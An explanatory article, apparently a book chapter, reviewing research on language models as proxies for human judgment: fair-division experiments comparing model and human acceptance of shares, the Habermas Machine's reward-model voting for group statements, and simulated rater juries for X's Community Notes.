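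Models and people in the study agreed most at the extremes. They mostly gave the same verdict when a quarter of the crew got at least half the treasure, and when a share was just below the maximin share. This suggests that the models understood the task, but a group has little use for a stand-in judge that is dependable only in extreme cases.

### Strict about compromises, lenient about everything else

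The next table shows how often people and four of the models judged a share fair, sorted by the strongest criterion the division was chosen to meet.

| | Agreement with individuals | Envy-free | Proportional | Maximin share | PROP1 | EF1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 81% | 66% | 46% | 48% | 39% |
| Phi-4-14B | 67% | 97% | 64% | 19% | 21% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 63% | 82% | 58% | 42% | 42% | 34% |
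| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 96% | 48% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 61% | 100% | 47% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 4% |

People and models rank the criteria in the same order. Han and colleagues conclude that models hold shares to a stricter threshold. This is true in the three right-hand columns, where people accept a compromise about half the time and the most advanced models almost never do. The envy-free column shows the reverse: GPT-5.6-Terra accepted every envy-free share, while people rejected about one in five. The models differ from people less in being strict than in applying a rule consistently.

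In treatment 1, the three advanced reasoning models seem to have judged shares by whether they were at least a quarter of the total. Leaving out the extreme shares, the models accepted 33 or 34 per cent of what they were offered, while people accepted 80 per cent. One third of these shares were proportional. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted all 60 proportional shares, one of the 60 PROP1 shares and none of the 60 maximin shares. The quarter rule would reject a pirate's share of 58 out of 241 because it is 2.25 too low.

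Only DeepSeek-70B has acceptance rates close to people's in every column, but it matched individual answers just 63 per cent of the time, less often than Phi-4, whose rates are further off. A model can accept shares about as often as people do without accepting the same ones, which is the shuffling problem seen earlier in the restaurant ratings.

Models show the same regularity in Treatment 5, when they are offered a trade. They accepted between 80 and 85 per cent of swaps that would leave both pirates at least as well off, while people accepted 47.5 per cent. People also made 17 per cent of the swaps that would help the other pirate at their own expense. Six of the seven models made none of these, and Gemma-3-27B made about 2 per cent. Han and colleagues read the 17 per cent as a sign of concern for others. However, the percentages imply only about 40 opportunities of each kind, so people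 would have made seven such swaps, and some of them could have misread a screen full of numbers. Generosity may still play a part, because Hosseini and colleagues found that people made selfish swaps less often when they knew more about how the others valued the goods.

The models differed on swaps that would help only themselves. Phi-4, both Gemini models and GPT-5.6-Terra took at least 97 per cent of these swaps and DeepSeek-R1 took 35 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for people. A designer therefore can't assume that one model will err in the same direction as another that someone else has tested.

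### The question selects the criterion

Fairness judgments depend heavily on how the question is asked. People judged 73 per cent of shares fair when asked whether they were acceptable, but only 31 per cent counted as fair when the test was whether people would decline to swap. Most models' rates also fell, though DeepSeek-R1's rose from 25 to 46 per cent. The large drop among people suggests that the two questions measure different things. Someone can think a share fair and still swap it for a better one, so the answer to "would you swap?" partly reflects what they want.

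To find out what the models were responding to, Han and colleagues had another language model label the main criterion in the written reasoning behind 4,500 answers from DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-70B and Phi-4. When the prompt showed only the model's own bundle, the main criterion was whether the share was proportional in 75 to 100 per cent of the reasoning. When it showed every bundle and offered a swap, the models mostly considered their own gain, unless the division was envy-free. When it showed every bundle and asked whether the share was acceptable, the most common criterion was proportionality if the prompt gave only the model's own values, and envy-freeness if it also gave the others' values. The models reasoned about envy when the division was envy-free, whatever the question.

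Models can approve or reject the same division of goods depending on a sentence that the designer may have written without much thought. Smaller changes in wording matter too. Models approved less often when "fair" replaced "acceptable" and when the question asked about the "allocation" instead of the "share". The change from "acceptable" to "fair" affected the advanced reasoning models less.

The labels deserve some caution. A second model agreed with 77.5 per cent of them, but that model was DeepSeek-R1, so it was judging some of its own output. A model's written reasoning also may not reflect how it reached its answer, as the mismatch between restaurant choices and their explanations showed. However, the pattern in the answers supports the same conclusion and doesn't depend on the labels.

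Changing the story around the goods had less effect. Han and colleagues turned the pirates into siblings, competitors or refugees, and the ranking of the criteria mostly stayed the same. Exceptions included Phi-4, which accepted every proportional share of pirate treasure but only 27 per cent of proportional shares of disaster relief. Telling a model to be generous or selfish had no uniform effect. When told to be generous, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 37 per cent of PROP1 shares in treatment 1, up from none, which brought it closer to people. But it also rejected most of the shares worth half the total or more, which people hardly ever did.

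Han and colleagues suggest that designers treat the wording as part of the system's design and have the model report which criterion it applied. That report would help someone contest a decision, if it is accurate.

### Why training on human answers produced a yes-man

If a model's threshold is wrong, the obvious remedy is to show it human answers. Han and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-4 and Gemma-3-27B on 1,190 of the 1,500 answers and tested them on the other 310, which came from problems that the models had not seen. Phi-4's overall accuracy rose from 46 to 73 per cent. (It starts lower than in the main comparison because the test set is smaller and the prompts left out the earlier questions.)

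The improvement is less impressive in the individual treatments. In treatments 2 and 4, where people usually find their share acceptable, the tuned Phi-4 answered yes to every question. This raised its accuracy from 27 to 80 per cent in treatment 2 and from 6 to 64 per cent in treatment 4, but the model no longer distinguished a good share from a bad one. Gemma did worse after training, and its accuracy on the swap questions of treatment 3 fell from 70 to 16 per cent.

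When people mostly answer yes to a type of question, a model can improve a lot in training just by learning that yes is the usual answer, but it needs many more examples to learn which shares people refuse. Four answers per problem, from people who often disagree, are weak evidence about any particular share. Han and colleagues conclude only that the available data sets are too small, and they don't extend this conclusion to fine-tuning in general. In the restaurant study, fine-tuning on even fewer human ratings reproduced much of the spread of opinion.

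Part of the difference could come from how the researchers sampled the models' answers. Han and colleagues used a setting that makes a model return its most probable answer every time, wherever the model allowed it. If a tuned model had learned that 60 per cent of people would accept one share and 90 per cent would accept another, it would answer yes to both under that setting, and the difference it had learned would not show. The restaurant system drew several partly random answers for each case, so its answers could vary. Comparing Phi-4's probability of a yes with the proportion of people who said yes would reveal whether it had learned only the most common answer or had learned more that the setting hid.

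### When the model divides the goods itself

In the cases above, the model answers for one member who receives a share. A designer can also have a model act as a planner and divide the goods for everybody. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave four models ten division problems from a 2007 questionnaire by the economists Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe. They asked for the fairest division 100 times per problem and compared the results with people's earlier answers.

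One of those problems has three people, three goods and 5 units of money. The goods are worth the following to each person.

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Second person | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Third person | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If each person gets the good with their own number, they have 45, 40 and 45. If the second person also gets the money, everyone has exactly 45. Economists call this division *equitable* because it makes the gap between the best-off and the worst-off person as small as possible. But the third person still envies the first, because good 1 is worth 50 to them. Giving the money to the third person instead removes the envy and leaves the three with 45, 40 and 50.

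Among the human respondents, 55 per cent chose the equal division and 13 per cent chose the envy-free one. GPT-4o produced the equal division in 8 per cent of its attempts and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2 per cent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B never did. Across the ten problems, the models tended to produce divisions that wasted nothing or left no envy, and rarely produced an equal one unless it was also envy-free.

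When Hosseini and Khanna instead offered a menu of finished divisions, two of the models switched to favouring the equal one. GPT-4o picked it more than 60 per cent of the time in each of five problems, including the one above, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked it more than 70 per cent of the time overall. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 almost never did. A likely explanation is that an equal division is hard to find. The models' explanations describe handing out the goods one by one to whoever values them highly, which is quick but tends to miss the equal division. If so, a model's choice from a menu is better evidence of what it would favour than the division it generates, which is limited by what it can find.

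Giving models a menu of divisions does not spare a designer from asking people, however, because the researchers built their menu from the divisions that people had proposed most often. The menu also replaced one mismatch with another. In one problem, 33 per cent of people proposed the equal division, their most common answer, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked it more than 80 per cent of the time, again underrepresenting the people who gave other answers.

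Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, tested planners on thousands of random problems with two to ten people and one to five goods per person. They had no human answers for comparison, so their results show only how models respond to the word "fairly". They scored each division by how close it came to meeting EF1. A score of 35 per cent means that, in the worst case, someone values their own bundle at only 35 per cent of another person's, even with the best item removed from that other bundle. GPT-4o averaged 35 per cent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 36 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 17. All three reached at least 92 per cent of the highest possible total value. A standard algorithm, which chooses the division with the largest product of everyone's values, always meets EF1 and loses little total value, reaching 86 per cent of the maximum.

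The models were thus closer to the highest-sum rule than to any rule that limits envy. Telling them to satisfy EF1, and defining it, helped a little. GPT-4o and Gemini did better when the prompt presented EF1 as a puzzle about sets and numbers, with no mention of goods or fairness. Their scores then held steady on problems where they had previously fallen, perhaps because the word "fair" had brought in ideas that competed with the instruction. Claude kept favouring a higher total in both versions.

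It is doubtful that these results reflect a view about fairness, because a model that can't find a fair division can produce the same result as one that doesn't favour it. Cookson and colleagues told the models to return only the division, without any reasoning. Giving each good to whoever values it most is then almost the only method that needs no planning. When the prompt listed everyone's values for a good side by side, which makes that method easier, two of the three models reached a higher total value.

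The choice of problems also affects the results. The published study used generated values that put fairness and total value in sharper conflict. An earlier draft, *Don't Try This at Home* by Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, used simpler random values and reached a different main conclusion, that the models were not ready to divide goods unaided but Claude 3.5 Sonnet struck a reasonable balance. The models also came closer to EF1 on 4,835 real problems from Spliddit, a website that divides goods for its users, than on comparable artificial ones.

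All the planners in these comparisons date from 2024. Newer models may well search better, since three models from 2026 made no mistakes with the highest-sum and highest-minimum rules on Du's small tables. But better arithmetic won't necessarily bring a model's threshold closer to people's. GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent model Han and colleagues tested, separates the criteria more sharply than any of the others.

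### Whether a stricter stand-in is safer

A model that refuses every doubtful share on someone's behalf won't give away what that person deserved, but Han and colleagues argue that such refusals harm the people the system serves. Exact fairness is often impossible with indivisible goods, so a model that accepts nothing less may block a compromise that everyone would have accepted.

Suppose each of the four heirs sends a model to negotiate, and each model rejects anything below a proportional share. No division of one diamond and three trinkets satisfies all four models, so they never agree. The heirs themselves might have settled for one item each, perhaps after some complaints about the diamond.

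The acceptance rates suggest roughly how often a model would decide differently from the person it represents. People accepted 46 per cent of the shares in the maximin column and GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 0.7 per cent, so for at least 45 per cent of those shares, the model refused what the person it was paired with had accepted. It also accepted the 19 per cent of envy-free shares that people refused. If many systems adopted the same rule, the same compromises would fail wherever those systems were used.

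How much harm a refusal does depends on what happens next. If it only sends the question back to the person, it takes a minute of their time, and a wrongful acceptance could be much worse. If another round of bargaining follows, holding out might win a better share. The experiment can't show how these cases balance, because nobody in it bargained and no refusal had consequences. The argument that strictness blocks agreements is sound for cases like the heirs', but the size of the effect in practice is still a guess. The argument is reason enough not to treat a high threshold as a safety margin in a system that can't easily go back and ask.

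The human data also have limits. Participants came mostly from the United States and Canada, with only 30 in each treatment. Every problem had four people, ten items and additive values, so a pair of earrings would be worth exactly twice as much as a single earring. The criteria also don't account for need or merit. In the version with refugees, the prompt includes a number for the blanket's value but no information about who is cold.

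The participants also only imagined being members of the group. They pretended to be pirates, and the researchers told them that the trophy was worth 43 to them. A real heir may not be able to put a number on what her grandmother's ring is worth to her, and she may think that a brother who never visited shouldn't get a quarter of the estate.

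## Writing a group statement with simulated votes

The *Habermas Machine* is a Google DeepMind system that drafts joint statements for small groups of people. Participants gave their own opinions on public questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Its developers named the system after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who proposed that rational people would come to agree if they could deliberate under ideal conditions.

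A language model can write dozens of candidate statements in seconds, but people can't read that fast. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022), participants had about a minute to rate each statement. At that pace, rating 16 drafts would take longer than the roughly 15 minutes the Habermas Machine takes for a whole question. In both that paper's system and the Habermas Machine, which grew out of it, a model predicts how each person would judge the drafts, and people read only the few that score best on those predictions.

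### Weighing one person's dissent

In the 2022 system, groups of four or five UK residents wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to lower the speed limit on roads. A fine-tuned language model read the opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements. A *reward model*, which predicts how much a person would like or agree with a text, then scored every candidate for every member. The same reward model was used for everyone. It was *personalised* by including the member's written opinion in its input, and it had no other information about that member.

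Bakker and colleagues combined the scores with a *social welfare function*, a formula that turns individual scores into one group score, with more or less weight on the worst-off member. If $u_i$ is the predicted agreement of person *i* in a group of *n*, the group score is

$$W_\alpha=\left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha}+u_2^{1-\alpha}+\dots+u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}\qquad(\alpha\ge 0,\ \alpha\ne 1)$$

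The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly the formula penalizes inequality. When $\alpha$ is 0, the group score is the ordinary average. As $\alpha$ grows, low scores count for more, and in the limit the group score is the lowest individual score. When $\alpha$ is 1, the formula would divide by zero, so the group score is instead the *n*th root of the product of the scores.

Suppose three people's true agreement with statement A is 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and their true agreement with statement B is 0.6 each. The last column shows A's group score if the reward model wrongly predicts 0.65 for the dissenter.

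| Rule | A, true scores | B, true scores | A, dissenter predicted at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ($\alpha=0$) | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Product ($\alpha=1$) | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Minimum ($\alpha\to\infty$) | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

With the true scores, the mean picks A and the other two rules pick B. The choice changes at an $\alpha$ of about 0.59. With the mistaken prediction, all three rules pick A, as would a rule with any other value of $\alpha$, because even the lowest predicted score for A is higher than every score for B.

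The mean would have picked A even without the error, so the error changes the result only under the rules that were supposed to prevent that choice. A designer who chooses the minimum rule to protect the dissenter relies on the model to identify the dissenter. Any prediction above 0.6 for that person removes the protection, and a higher $\alpha$ can't restore it.

Bakker and colleagues compared all three rules with real groups and found no benefit from the more protective ones. Statements chosen for the highest predicted minimum should have pleased the least satisfied member most, but in the only comparison that chance couldn't easily explain, statements chosen by the mean did better for that member. The researchers suggest that choosing by the mean had already raised the lowest ratings, which left the other rules little room to improve them. Prediction error could also explain the result,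 since the predicted minimum depends on a single person's score, and the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

### From scores to ballots

The Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) present in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, uses a reward model to score each draft for each person. It uses these scores only to rank the drafts for that person, so it doesn't have to treat different people's scores as comparable.

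The developers trained this model on rankings from real participants, which they split into pairs of statements. If the model gives statements A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ for a particular person, the predicted chance that this person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Two statements with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a one-point lead gives a statement a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the model so that the statements people preferred get higher scores.

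The system combines the predicted rankings with the *Schulze method*, a voting rule that the developers chose because near-identical candidates don't split the vote. Suppose three of five people prefer A to B, and the drafts include three almost identical versions of A. If everyone named one favourite, A's supporters might each name a different version, and B would win with two votes. The Schulze method compares the drafts in pairs instead. Every version of A beats B by 3 to 2, so B can't win. (If the pairwise results form a circle, the method uses the sizes of the majorities to break it.)

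Rankings leave out how strongly people feel, so an agreement of 0.2 counts the same as one of 0.55. In the example with three people, two prefer A, and with only two statements the Schulze method is a majority vote, so A wins even if the model predicts the dissenter's ranking perfectly. Errors about A's two supporters now matter instead, because B wins if the model wrongly predicts that one of them prefers B. The voting rule does little for a lone dissenter, who has to rely on the next stage, where people criticise the winning statement.

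The full procedure mixes simulated and real votes.

| Step | What happens | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each person privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words | None |
| 2 | One model writes 16 drafts, the reward model predicts each person's ranking, and the Schulze method picks a winner; the system repeats this to produce several statements | Simulated |
| 3 | People rate and rank those statements, and the Schulze method picks a winner | Real |
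| 4 | Each person privately criticises the winner | None |
| 5 | The system writes and selects revised statements, using the opinions, the critiques and the first winner | Simulated |
| 6 | People rate and rank the revised statements | Real |
| 7 | People choose between the first winner and the revised one | Real |

Published descriptions of step 2 differ. According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), people rank the top four statements from the simulated vote. Tessler and colleagues describe repeating the whole simulated vote for each statement, so the four statements would be the winners of four batches, with 64 drafts in total. In both versions, predicted votes eliminate most of the drafts, and nobody learns how the group would have ranked them.

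### What the groups thought of the statements

The 2024 research involved 5,734 people. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. They trained the mediators, who weren't professionals, and promised them a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members then saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, with no round of critiques. They preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time.

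The machine's statements were also longer, at about 126 words against 105, and length affected the ratings. Members still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

Another 155 people from outside the groups rated the same statements and found the machine's clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. According to the article's opening summary, outside judges also rated the machine higher for perceived fairness, but the detailed results show no significant difference in whether a statement summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view. The summary may be referring to a related question, on which the judges thought the machine's statements were less likely to express the writer's own opinion.

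The critiques seem to help. In three more sets of groups, with 1,692 participants in total, people preferred the revised statement to the first winner 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had worked on it, so the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then compare revisions that used their critiques with revisions that ignored them. Groups ranked the revisions that used the critiques higher.

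The critiques also gave dissenters' opinions more weight. Tessler and colleagues converted the opinions and statements into numerical summaries and measured where each fell between agreeing and disagreeing with the question. People in the minority made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. These weights are averages over many groups and cover only one dimension, so they can't show whether a particular dissenter's main point appeared in the revised statement.

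### How good the predictions are

Han and colleagues' fine-tuned models could raise their accuracy by learning that people usually accept their share. A reward model can't do the same with pairs of statements, because the participant preferred one statement in every pair. But it could still raise its accuracy by learning which statements nearly everybody likes, whatever their opinion.

Bakker and colleagues tested whether their system's statements were generic by leaving out some members' opinions without telling them. Those members agreed with the statements about half a point less, on a 7-point scale, than the members whose opinions the system used, but rated the writing quality almost the same. The system as a whole clearly responds to what people write. However, the omission affected both the drafting and the selection of statements, so the result doesn't show how much the reward model's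 predictions depend on the individual.

The same researchers tested their reward model's accuracy directly by counting how often it picked the statement a participant had preferred from a pair. The model was more accurate than six simple methods, including always choosing the longer statement and choosing the one with more words in common with the participant's opinion. A second round of training improved its accuracy by only about 1 per cent.

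The main text of the 2024 article gives no accuracy figure for the Habermas Machine's reward model. Its supplement compares the reward model with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general-purpose model. According to *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, Gemini predicted people's rankings better than chance but significantly worse than the small, fine-tuned reward model. Training on human rankings evidently helped, but the reward model could still be wrong often.

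The evidence that the simulated vote improves the final statement is mixed. Bakker and colleagues compared their full system with the same fine-tuned writer returning a single draft. People agreed more with the statements chosen by simulated vote, but the gain was modest. In the researchers' statistical model, selection raised agreement by 0.12 units, while fine-tuning the writer raised it by 0.40 compared with giving the original model a few examples. On unfamiliar topics the two gains were closer, at 0.26 and 0.35.

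The order seems to be reversed for the Habermas Machine. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the developers removed parts of the system in turn and found that the simulated vote was the part most responsible for statements that groups strongly endorsed. The two systems have different reward models and voting rules, so both findings could be right.

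A test outside DeepMind found no clear benefit from having more drafts to choose from. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) describes a version of the machine that used Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, to write the statements. It scored 15.54 with one draft and 15.55 with 50, where lower is better, with no steady trend in between. But the score came from a language model, not from human raters, and was based on how predictable the text was, so it could easily miss an improvement that a reader would notice. The result is therefore weak evidence against the original machine, but it is a reason to repeat the test with human participants.

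The dissenter example raises the more specific question of whether the model predicts the rankings of people in the minority as well as everyone else's. The developers have released their participants' data, so other researchers could rerun a reward model and compare its predictions with real rankings for each group. That comparison would cover only the statements that people saw, so it would miss any draft that a dissenter would have loved but the model wrongly rejected.

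Tessler and colleagues (2026) accept that probably no model will ever predict preferences perfectly, but argue that a fair system must be equally accurate for everyone. They warn that a reward model may wrongly predict the preferences of people who belong to underrepresented groups, struggle to express their views, or write in non-standard English. They suggest showing participants their predicted rankings and letting them correct mistakes, or asking a clarifying question when the model is uncertain about someone. In the example, the dissenter could then object to the 0.65 before it affected the result. The 2024 experiments included neither safeguard, and a clarifying question wouldn't help if the model were confident in a wrong prediction.

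### Neutrality, agreement and the participants' role

People may accept a machine's statement too readily because they think of software as objective. This worry is reasonable, since the outside judges thought the machine's statements were less personal. A human mediator has opinions about Brexit, and a language model can pick up a political slant from its training text, but readers may be less likely to look for the model's slant.

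Tessler and colleagues tested whether slanted statements swayed people, using an online citizens' assembly of 200 people who were demographically representative of the UK. Groups that received more statements leaning towards one side of an issue weren't significantly more likely to move to that side. This is somewhat reassuring, but the analysis measured only how far a statement leaned for or against a proposal, so it could miss a slant in which arguments the statement used. The 2026 paper acknowledges that the opposite reaction is also possible, because some people distrust a result when they learn that an algorithm produced it.

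Other critics object to making agreement the goal. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, uses the Habermas Machine as a case study of the ideas about democracy that designers build into such tools. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises his argument that the quantity a system maximises, its training data and its voting rule all reflect a view of what deliberation is for. The same paper describes Volpe's objection that Habermas himself doesn't argue for steering deliberation towards consensus.

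The developers reply that people can endorse a statement without sharing a single view, because it can set out where the group agrees and disagrees, and members may support it as a fair record. This answers part of the objection, since such a statement can win if members like it. However, the system selects for predicted approval, which does not favour keeping a disagreement that most members would prefer to leave out. Tessler and colleagues also conceded in 2026 that maximising endorsement in large groups could lead to short, bland statements.

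Another complaint is that participants write, rank and criticise in private and never talk to one another. *Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post from the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. Palomo Hernández and Oleart worry that treating a political problem as a technical one takes the politics out of it.

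Human mediators also meet people separately, and privacy may let participants be more candid. Tessler and colleagues offer some evidence that mediation does more than let people read one another's views. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after sessions with the machine, but didn't change among 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions. Neither group held a conversation, so the comparison can't show whether the machine works better than talking. In an exploratory analysis, agreement rose by a similar amount when the human mediator's statement won, so the gain may come from having a mediator of any kind. The developers acknowledge that their format loses body language and the chance to build relationships.

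Their best answer to the complaint about people's role is that people vote after the model does. The 2026 paper describes the machine's statements as proposals for participants to criticise, revise, and approve or reject. Participants can use a critique to restore a point that the simulated vote eliminated, which they couldn't do if they only chose among finished drafts.

The vote in the experiments was weaker than that description suggests. A ranking always has a winner, even if everyone dislikes all the statements, and in the last question people could choose only between two texts that the machine had written. In one set of groups, people reported in a third of the rounds that their own original opinion still expressed their view best. Letting people reject every statement would show how often a group prefers to have no joint statement.

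Keeping the human vote meaningful may become harder as groups grow. Tessler and colleagues imagine 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find a statement for each table, then combine the tables' statements in clusters of ten, and finally combine the clusters. From the second stage on, the reward model would presumably have to use the statement the machine wrote for each table to predict how that whole table would rank a draft. If a resident's view lost out at their table, the input might no longer include it. All 1,000 residents could still rank the four short statements at the end, since reading them would take each person only a few minutes.

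## Selecting fact-checking notes with a simulated jury

The Habermas Machine predicts the votes of a few people who have each just written an opinion. Community Notes, X's program for adding context to misleading posts, has many thousands of raters, most of whom have written nothing about any given post. But there is a long public record of their ratings, and a model can learn from it how a particular person tends to rate.

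### How X decides which notes to show

Volunteers propose notes and rate one another's as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. The platform doesn't take a majority vote. Its algorithm looks for notes that appeal to raters who usually disagree, an approach called *bridging*. The core of the algorithm is a formula that predicts rater *u*'s rating of note *n*:

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

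Here $\mu$ is the general level of ratings, $i_u$ is how generous the rater is, $f_u$ is the rater's viewpoint, and $f_n$ is how strongly the note appeals to one side. The algorithm estimates all of these from the ratings alone. Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that the estimated viewpoint closely matches the left-right divide in politics. The note's helpfulness score, $i_n$, captures the approval that generosity and viewpoint don't explain. X shows the note if this score is high enough.

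Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning raters judge two notes. The raters are all equally generous, and the two sides are equally far from the centre.

| | Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | All raters | Average of the two sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 100% | 0% | 80% | 50% |
| Note B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Note A would win a majority vote, but the formula attributes much of A's support to its slant. The helpfulness score therefore follows the last column, and B wins.

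The algorithm also pulls every score towards zero, which affects notes with more ratings less. If the pull had the weight of five ratings, a note whose ratings alone would give it a score of 0.5 would get 0.25 after 5 ratings and 0.45 after 45.

Most notes fail one of these two requirements. According to *Supernotes*, 91 per cent of posts with at least one proposed note displayed none. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that a note generally needs at least ten ratings to reach helpful status, and that 54 per cent of undecided notes have fewer. The other 46 per cent have enough ratings but remain undecided.

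Agreement is harder to reach on political topics. Renée DiResta, who runs an AI note writer for election rumours, gives an example in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (in the newsletter Agents of Influence). After a false claim spread that the politician James Talarico had been in a mental institution, people and bots proposed more than a hundred notes on the most prominent posts, but only about 2 per cent had reached helpful status when she checked. De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) argue in *The Trust-Consensus Paradox* that the features that make the scheme credible also limit it on polarising subjects.

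### A jury of predicted raters

*Supernotes*, the 2024 system by De, Baxter and colleagues, is designed to write a note that both sides will accept. An LLM combines the notes people have proposed for a post into 100 candidates. A neural network trained on 2.1 million past ratings then predicts how likely each real rater in a sample is to find each candidate helpful. These predicted ratings form a *simulated jury*. The platform's own algorithm scores the candidates as if those raters had voted, and the system selects the one with the highest score.

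The network predicted single ratings with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.85. This means that if one rating is picked at random from those where the rater found the note helpful, and another from those where the rater didn't, the network gives the first a higher probability of being "helpful" 85 per cent of the time. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

A high AUC doesn't guarantee a good choice of note, because the two ratings it compares can come from different people and different posts. A model could do well just by learning which raters are generous and which posts attract good notes. Such a model would give every note on a post the same score, so it couldn't help choose among them.

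The researchers therefore also tested whole posts. The simulated jury identified the most helpful note on 70 per cent of them, 1.94 times as often as chance. The network has clearly learned something about the notes themselves, but the result is less impressive than the AUC suggests. Picking at random would succeed about 36 per cent of the time, as we'd expect if posts typically had two or three notes. Choosing the best of 100 candidates is much harder, especially when one LLM has written them all from the same material. Nobody knows how often the jury succeeds at this, since the platform's raters never saw those candidates.

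Errors in predicting individuals' ratings average out only if they go in different directions. Suppose 70 per cent of raters on each side would find one note helpful, while 90 per cent of the left and 40 per cent of the right would find another helpful. Averaged across the two sides, the first note should win by 70 to 65. If the network overestimates the right's approval of the second note by 15 points, the second wins by 72.5 to 70, even if the network's other three estimates are perfect. A bigger jury wouldn't help, because the network would make the same error about the added right-leaning jurors.

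### Why the jury should not always give the likeliest rating

The system also has to turn each probability into a rating. The researchers found that choosing the most likely rating, the obvious method, overstated how helpful the notes were.

Suppose each of 100 jurors has a 90 per cent chance of finding one note helpful and a 60 per cent chance of finding another helpful. If the simulated jury records only each juror's most likely rating, both notes get 100 helpful ratings, even though about 40 jurors would probably not find the second one helpful. The fine-tuned model that accepted every share of pirate treasure may have had the same problem.

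*Supernotes* instead draws each rating at random according to its probability, which gives the two notes about 90 and 60 helpful ratings. This restores the dissenting ratings and the ranking of the notes.

Sampled ratings are reliable only if the model's probabilities are accurate. A model is *calibrated* if events it assigns a 60 per cent chance happen about 60 per cent of the time. An overconfident model might assign each juror a 95 per cent chance of liking the second note, and sampling would then reproduce most of the inflation. Sampling also adds random variation. If each of 100 jurors has a 60 per cent chance of rating a note helpful, the jury will usually produce between 50 and 70 helpful ratings. Choosing the top-rated of 100 candidates therefore tends to favour notes with lucky draws.

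### What recruited readers preferred

In the first human experiment, participants preferred the selected note to the best existing one 75.2 per cent of the time. This figure reflects both the LLM's rewriting of the material and the simulated jury's choice among the results. A second experiment isolated the jury's contribution by comparing the selected note with an LLM summary that no jury had selected. Participants preferred the selected note 61.5 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean selection made no difference.

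A rough calculation suggests that the jury was useful but that the rewriting probably mattered more. If the Habermas Machine's formula for pairs of statements also describes these preferences, an unselected summary would beat the best existing note about 65 per cent of the time, and the jury would account for a little over 40 per cent of the selected note's lead on that formula's scale. The calculation is rough because the two figures come from separate experiments.

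The participants differed from the platform's raters in ways that could matter. The researchers recruited them and gave them notes to judge, whereas volunteers on X choose which notes to rate. Li and Bakker warn that recruited participants may also respond partly to what they think the researchers expect. And when people have to choose between two notes, they can't say that the post needs no note.

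That last difference mattered on X. When Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer there, raters with reservations about its notes called them unnecessary more often than they did with human notes on the same posts (36.6 per cent against 25.7). The AI writer sometimes treated jokes and opinions as factual claims and corrected them.

The simulated jury also avoids the platform's shortage of ratings. A jury of 100 members gives every candidate note 100 ratings, while a note on the platform may get five. The jury's winner could therefore be the best note available and still never appear on the platform, because too few people rated it there.

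### AI writers on X since 2025

X announced on 1 July 2025 that outside developers could build AI note writers, with the slogan "AI helping humans. Humans still in charge" (The Week, 2025). The first one began operating that September. Under X's rules, only human ratings can make a note public. Miller and colleagues describe an interface that lets a program find posts, evaluate drafts, submit and delete notes, and read their ratings, but doesn't let it rate anything.

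However, prediction now plays a large role before that vote. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes for its operator, SpaceXAI, built the *Community Writer*, which produced 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of those shown in June 2026. Unlike *Supernotes*, it researches posts itself instead of merging existing notes, and its main filter doesn't simulate individual raters when predicting whether a note will reach helpful status.

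The largest feed contained 682,889 posts over four weeks. A first model selected 17 per cent of them as likely to end up with a helpful note. The writer drafted notes for 76,787 posts and, after further filtering, submitted notes for 8,981. Raters found a note helpful on 946 of those posts. No rater saw the rejected drafts, so the number of good ones among them is unknown.

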